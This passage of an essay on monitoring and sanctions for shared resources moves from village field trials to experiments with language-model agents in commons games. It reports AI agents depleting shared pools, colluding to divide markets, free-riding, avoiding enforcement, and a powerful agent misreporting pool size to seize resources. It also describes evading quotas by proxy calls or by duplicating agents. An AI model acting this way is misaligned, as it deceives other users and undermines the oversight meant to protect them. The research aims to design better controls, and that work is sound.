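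Slough and colleagues found that, across the six trials, monitoring reduced use of the resource and increased users' satisfaction and knowledge, all "by modest amounts". According to Purohit's policy brief on the trials, the effects were largest where overuse was most severe. Monitoring had no consistent effect on people's sense of stewardship, which rose in Liberia and fell in Peru. Random assignment removes the selection problem that limits the case studies, so the average effect is good evidence that outsiders can introduce monitoring and that it helps a little, though it is weaker evidence about any single place.

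Outsiders can't always get monitoring started, either. In five countries, at least 80% of the communities in the programme monitored in every quarter. In Brazil far fewer did, and the number fell over the year. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* links the low uptake to physical obstacles and to difficulty coordinating among leaders or residents. Groundwater is also hard to measure, and the sensors didn't work in every community.

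### Where the Ugandan trees went

*Can community monitoring save the commons?* (Eisenbarth, Graham and Rigterink, 2021) reports on a trial in Uganda in which six residents of each monitored village measured tree cutting and other forest use along set paths every month and presented the results at village meetings. Most villages already had regular patrols, but mainly by outsiders, and residents volunteered as monitors in only 8% of villages. The trial's average effect therefore shows what community monitors add to outside enforcement.

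Overall forest use hardly changed. The estimated effect was less than a tenth of a standard deviation and not statistically significant. Satellite images suggest that this was because forest loss shifted from monitored areas to nearby ones. In the monitored areas, 0.2% of the forest disappeared, compared with 0.4% in villages without the programme, a saving of about 450 square metres per village. But forest loss rose by about 12,600 square metres per village in nearby areas that the monitors rarely or never visited.

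Neither figure is precise. The saving depends on the statistical method, and the extra loss shrinks but doesn't disappear if the analysis leaves out two villages whose neighbours lost exceptional amounts of forest. Including land around people's homes brings the net effect close to zero. Residents of neighbouring villages may have done some of the cutting.

Eisenbarth and colleagues tentatively conclude that villagers moved their cutting because they feared sanctions. Villagers who went to forest meetings thought penalties more likely than those who didn't. However, actual penalties did not increase, and people who expect penalties may be more inclined to attend. Villagers' views on whether breaking the rules was acceptable barely changed. People who only fear getting caught have no reason to spare unmonitored trees. Eisenbarth and colleagues suggest monitoring a larger area or making the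 unmonitored parts impossible to predict, much as a random draw does for inspections.

### What to test in a pilot

An authority that wants to know how its own users will respond can vary three things in a trial: how strict enforcement is, how the enforcer gets the job, and whether users can talk to one another. Two versions of each, such as a weak and a strong penalty, make eight combinations. The trial should also include some groups that carry on without any change, which the firewood experiment did not have.

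The trial has to last long enough for users to discover how often the authority inspects. If Cardenas and colleagues had stopped after three rounds, they would have reported that a weak rule raised earnings by a third. The Ugandan results are also a reason to measure use outside the monitored area. A parking authority, for example, should count cars in the surrounding streets.

A pilot also needs many separate groups, because people in the same group influence one another. In the firewood experiment, earnings rose by about 118 points in the compliant group and fell by an average of 77 in the other four, a standard deviation of at least 87 points in the changes. With that much variation, a trial needs at least 12 groups per side to have an 80% chance of detecting a 100-point difference, roughly the gain from talking. Detecting a 37-point difference, the size of the fall under the rule, would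 require about 90 per side.

Testing all three features together requires fewer groups than testing them separately, because every group provides data for each comparison. Twenty-four groups, three for each combination, would be enough to detect a 100-point effect of any one feature. The results from Colombia differed on whether two features reinforce each other, and detecting such an interaction of the same size would take about four times as many groups.

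## How AI agents behave under monitoring and sanctions

More and more of the agents that share digital resources are language-model agents, in which a model trained to produce text repeatedly picks an action and receives the result. The agents in the CA3NONY simulations followed a fixed rule, and the villagers in Colombia and Uganda brought habits and loyalties from outside the experiment. A language-model agent chooses actions based on its instructions and training, so results about fixed rules or about people may not apply to it.

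### The simulated fishery

Most of the tests descend from GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In its main version, five copies of the same model share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month goes as follows:

1. Each agent privately decides how many tons to catch.
2. The simulation carries out the catches and publishes them.
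3. The agents discuss the situation in ordinary language.
4. The remaining fish double in number, up to the limit of 100 tons.

From a full lake, the agents can catch 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons each. If each agent takes 12 tons a month instead, the stock falls to 80 tons after the first month and 40 after the second, and the lake is empty in the third. The stock collapses for good if it falls below 5 tons. The main measure is the survival rate, the share of runs in which the stock lasts 12 months. Two other versions, with sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic.

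GPT-4o did best of the fifteen models that Piatti and colleagues tested, keeping the shared resource from running out in 53% of runs. Most of the smaller models used it up in the first month. Agents could see who had taken too much and complain about it, but could not punish anyone. When the researchers added a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit, the share of GPT-4o runs in which the resource lasted fell to 33%, and the average catch per agent fell by almost half. In at least one run, though, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

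That was in 2024, and newer models often do better. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) used a similar game in which GPT-5 and o3 survived every run when all agents had equal power. But GPT-4o did too, so the game must be easier. One likely reason is that its agents earn a share of whatever they leave in the pool each round. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight recent models in the fishery game. Without any rules, at least one agent lasted all 12 rounds in 72.5% of runs, but the figure ranged from 0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 100% for GPT-5.4 Mini. None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026.

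Agents can still deplete a shared resource when demand exceeds what it can replenish. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, had four copies of a model draw electricity from a shared reserve that replenished itself. The agents were told to keep their own supply going and could not communicate. All three model families preserved the reserve when demand did not exceed its maximum replenishment. When demand was 20% above that level, the agents requested about their full demand in the early rounds, and the reserve soon fell below its most productive level. The researchers calculated that even purely selfish users with a discount factor of 0.95 would have preserved the reserve, but the agents behaved as if they cared much less about the future than that.

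Suspensions do little to deter impatient agents, so if language-model agents act impatiently, an authority should prefer penalties that take effect at once, such as the loss of a deposit. The evidence for impatience is indirect, however, because Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues inferred it from how the reserve changed over time, and no agent in their experiment faced a sanction.

### Rules that agents write for themselves

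One way to add enforcement is to let the agents create it. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), the agents elect a leader who steers the discussion, but each agent still decides its own catch, whereas Rehm's agents can bind one another.

Each of his five agents needs 7 tons of fish per round. An agent that falls short draws on its savings and drops out permanently once they are gone. After fishing and talking, each agent may propose a law written as a short computer program. The law can cap catches, change penalties, move resources between agents and a common treasury, or expel members. The software tests the proposed law on a copy of the game and returns any errors for correction. If a majority votes for it, the law runs automatically in every later round until the agents repeal or amend it.

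Rehm compared 40 runs with laws and 40 without in each of three environments. A run counted as a success if it lasted all 12 rounds and no agent dropped out through poverty.

| Environment | Sustainable catch per round | Needed by five agents | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Duress | falls to 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | falls to 28 | 35 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

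The gain of 22.5 percentage points under abundance amounts to nine runs out of 40. Four of the nine came from Claude Haiku 4.5, whose agents emptied the lake in every run without laws. The result is statistically significant alone (p = 0.035) but not after Rehm's correction for six such comparisons (p = 0.21), so I would treat it as no more than promising.

The laws that the agents adopted across the three environments were mostly quotas:

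| Type of law | Proposed | Adopted | Share of all adopted laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on catches | 1,012 | 358 | 67% |
| Welfare or redistribution | 641 | 150 | 28% |
| Expulsion | 464 | 13 | 2% |
| Other | 54 | 10 | 2% |

Monitoring does not appear in the table because the agents didn't need to arrange it. The software already recorded every catch and, unless a law changed the penalty rate, took back everything above an agent's limit. A law that limited catches therefore came with perfect monitoring and a sanction, and the agents only had to choose the limit. Rehm's categories don't show how many laws changed the penalty.

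Expulsion here was mainly a way to reduce demand, though it could also serve as a sanction. The expulsion laws that Rehm prints remove members based on their position in a list, length of membership or poverty, not misconduct.

Fatal scarcity shows a limit of quotas in general. Dividing 28 tons equally among five agents gives each 5.6 tons, less than any of them can live on, so equal quotas would have ruined everybody even with perfect compliance. Four agents could have survived, but the agents nearly always voted down proposals to expel a member. Starting with 100 units in the treasury raised the success rate to 27.5%, almost entirely through redistribution. Letting the models reason longer before deciding also raised it to 27.5%, but the group had shrunk in every one of those successes.

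Rehm also held votes on single expulsion laws outside the game. Only 8% of votes favoured a law when the ballot showed that it would expel a named agent at once, but 55% favoured the same law when it would expel someone only in a future crisis. In another version, a note told voters that expulsion required a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning. The law met none of these conditions, and support for removing another agent fell from 50% to 22.5%. A note that the expelled agent would not survive lowered support only to about 40%. These votes were about sacrifice rather than punishment, so the lesson for sanctions is tentative. Still, an authority that wants agents to consent to its penalties would probably do well to seek their consent before anyone has committed an offence, and to publish its evidence when it accuses someone.

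### Leaving punishment to the agents

In Rehm's fishery, the agents gave up nothing to apply sanctions. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would spend their own tokens on them. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose between a group with sanctions and one without. It then decided how much to give to its group's common fund, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. Members of the group with sanctions could spend one token to take three from another member or to give another member one.

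If all seven agents are in that group, a token in the fund returns 0.23 to the agent that gave it. An agent therefore gains about 15.4 by keeping all 20 of its tokens. If each of the other six used one punishment token against it, it would lose 18, which is more than it gained. But each of the six does better if the others do the punishing, so enforcement has the same free-rider problem as the fund.

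The study compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It counted giving 5 tokens or fewer as free-riding.

| Model | Average gift (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Free-riding | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 |
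| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 |

The reasoning models (the last five rows) chose the group with sanctions 58% of the time on average, compared with 89% for the ordinary models, and most of them free-rode at least occasionally. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that nothing enforced cooperation in the group without sanctions, so giving nothing would earn it the most.

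Reasoning models mostly avoided enforcement by staying out of the group that had it, but several of those that joined used punishment more, relative to rewards, than the ordinary models did. All the models preferred rewards to punishments, whereas people in the experiment the study was based on gave 1.66 punishments for every reward.

The models in the table are also old now, and two of the rows (o1-preview and o3-mini with high reasoning) are based on a single run. Longer reasoning helped Rehm's agents under fatal scarcity, so it doesn't always hurt the group. The game also gave the agents new labels every round, so nobody could track repeat offenders.

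Models seem to differ greatly in their willingness to enforce rules. An authority that leaves punishment to the agents therefore depends on which models their owners use, and a software update could suddenly leave it without enforcers. Rewarding agents for each violation they find, as in the token scheme for website posts, would at least give the self-interested ones a reason to take part.

Punishment may also have to continue indefinitely to sustain cooperation. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) built a simulated commons in which agents can inspect a random neighbour, punish it at a loss to themselves, copy more successful neighbours and vote on a harvest limit. In an initial check of the design with ten simple agents that followed fixed rules, cooperation faded after the researchers switched punishment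 off partway through. That result matches earlier findings about people, but it doesn't show how quickly language models would stop cooperating. In the language-model version, each agent decides whether a neighbour deserves punishment by reading a written summary rather than applying a numerical test, so two agents can judge the same harvest differently.

Self-policing is even harder in large groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) start from the example of many AI assistants, each working for a different user, sharing an online service that slows down for everyone when total use is too high. They asked three models to write strategies, some selfish and some public-spirited, and turned these into programs that could play in groups of up to 256. The programs saw only how many others had cooperated in the last round, and there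 was no enforcement. In a further simulation, users copied the choices of users who were doing better. In larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and total payoffs were low.

In Willis and colleagues' public goods game, a contribution of 1 returns 0.5 to the contributor in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. They also mention a real case in which AI crawlers collecting training data overloaded small code-hosting sites and took some down.

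### A ruler who can take everything

An outside authority avoids these problems if it has no interest in the resource. Borah's study shows what can happen when the most powerful party is also a user. Four agents share a pool of $120, and whatever they leave doubles each round, up to $120 again. In the basic game all four choose at the same time and may take at most $30 each. Borah then changed the position of one agent in three ways:

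- A boss has the same limit as the others but chooses last, after seeing what they took.
- A king also chooses last and may take everything that remains.
- A king who controls information can, in addition, tell the others a false figure for the size of the pool before they choose.

Across eleven models, the survival rate was on average 34.5% lower with a boss than with equal agents, 72.7% lower with a king and 87.3% lower with a king who could lie. For six of these models, the next table shows the share of runs in which the pool lasted 12 rounds, with five runs per cell.

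| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The kings mostly ruined themselves too. If each of the other three takes $15, $75 remains. Under the game's payoff rule, a king who takes all of it earns 25 points once and then nothing, because the pool is gone. A king who takes $15 earns 20 points and can do so again in every later round. Seizing the pool makes sense only in the last round, which is when GPT-4o and o3 took their large shares in the successful runs that Borah illustrates. Several models emptied the pool when they were king, even though the models answered correctly at least 92% of the time when Borah asked them directly whether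 immediate or sustainable extraction would earn more over several rounds.

In a separate test, o4-mini recognised every false report of the pool's size, but its groups still survived only 1.2 rounds on average under a king who could lie. The subjects could not impose sanctions and had nobody to appeal to.

Unlike a monitoring authority, Borah's king has no duty to enforce anything, but he has much of the power a corrupt authority would have. He sees everyone's use, acts after them and controls the official figures. GPT-5 sustained the pool as a boss but never as a king, which suggests that limiting what the authority itself may take matters a lot for preserving the resource. The simplest safeguard is to bar the authority from using the resource at all. If its compensation has to come from the pool, someone else should set the amount, and users should be able to check the authority's figures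 against an independent measurement.

### A neutral monitor with fixed penalties

The closest test of an outside monitor with sanctions is *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), which studies collusion between firms. Two language-model agents ran competing firms that sold several goods. In each round, the firms chose how much of each good to produce, and prices fell as total output rose. Earlier research had found that, without being told to, such agents learn to divide the market between them, so that each dominates some of the goods and prices stay high.

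The experiment had three conditions, with 90 runs each. In the first, the agents pursued profit. In the second, their instructions also banned collusion. In the third, one program watched the public market results for signs of collusion, and another imposed penalties from a list that the agents could read in advance. Every decision went into a log that nobody could alter. The programs didn't change what the agents chose to produce.

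Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without any rules and in 5.6% with monitoring and penalties. The written ban did not reliably reduce collusion. The ban's failure may be the more useful finding for someone designing a quota, because the easiest way to limit an AI agent is to write the limit into its instructions.

The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the penalties from that of the published rules and the firms' knowledge that they were being watched. A quota would also create different incentives. Colluding firms gain together at their customers' expense, while an agent that exceeds its quota gains at the expense of the other agents, who would want it caught. Exceeding a quota is also much easier to recognise than collusion, which the monitor had to infer from patterns of output.

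### Quotas on computing, calls and money

We know of no published experiment in which an outside monitor gave each of several competing language-model agents a quota of computing time, calls to an online service or money, and measured how they responded. One may well exist, since the field is moving quickly. For now, the case for such quotas rests on the related evidence above and on engineering practice.

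*Agent Contracts* (2026) describes soft and hard ways to enforce an agent's resource budget. Soft enforcement tells the agent how much of its budget remains, which the agent may ignore. Hard enforcement uses an external program that counts what the agent has used after each action and stops it once it exceeds the limit, so enforcement doesn't depend on the agent's willingness to comply.

Even then, agents can slightly exceed their budgets. Use is usually measured in tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word, and the monitor cannot count a call's tokens until the call ends. An agent that has used 98,000 tokens of a 100,000-token budget can start a call that takes 8,000 and finish 6% over. If 50 agents share one budget and each has a call of that size under way when the budget runs out, the excess could reach 400,000 tokens. A monitor that must enforce a strict limit can reserve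 the most tokens a call could use before allowing it and release the unused ones afterwards.

Whoever sets a quota must also decide what to count. An agent usually sends the model its whole history with every call, so its calls get longer as it works. If the history grows by 5,000 tokens each time, the agent sends 275,000 tokens over ten calls, while an agent that asks ten separate questions of 5,000 tokens sends only 50,000. A quota on calls would treat the two agents alike. But the server can often store its work on the earlier part of the history and reuse it, which makes the real difference in computing much smaller. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (2026), which deals with fairness among agents on such servers, describes different kinds of access that providers already sell: machines for a single customer, reserved capacity with guaranteed speed, and shared capacity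 whose speed depends on how busy the system is. Users compete for the same capacity from moment to moment only in the last kind, so a quota would matter most there.

### Complete logs and disposable identities

Part of an authority's job is far easier with digital resources than with fisheries or forests. Every request passes through a gateway that can log it, so the authority can inspect all requests at almost no cost. The gateway can also block requests that exceed the quota, so the authority hardly needs penalties.

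These advantages don't extend to what agents do outside the gateway. An agent that has used up its quota may ask another to make calls on its behalf, and the logs would then show both agents within their quotas.

Identity is a bigger problem. The owner of an AI agent can start ten more copies in a second, which a fishing company can't do with boats. Suppose 16 owners share a service equally, with one agent each. If one of them runs ten agents and every agent has the same quota, that owner's share rises from 6% to 40% without any agent breaking a rule. Suspension is already weak because agents can return under new names, and it deters the many agents that exist for only one task even less, since they have no future access to lose. *Agent Contracts* therefore just stops these agents and places responsibility on the program that handed out the budgets.

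Quotas and penalties could be attached to the person or company behind the agents, but how feasible that is depends on who runs the system. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. In the first, one organisation governs all the agents and can inspect or stop any of them. In the second, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, and none can control the whole system alone. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no central authority, and the dangers include populations of agents that replicate and take over shared infrastructure.

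A company that rations computing among its own agents can tie each one to a team or a budget. A marketplace could require agents to register before they enter. The operator of an open service may not know who is behind a request, and Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the gaps that still need work. Until such standards exist, the operator can tie each quota to something expensive to duplicate, such as a deposit or a verified business account, and give unidentified agents one small allowance to share.
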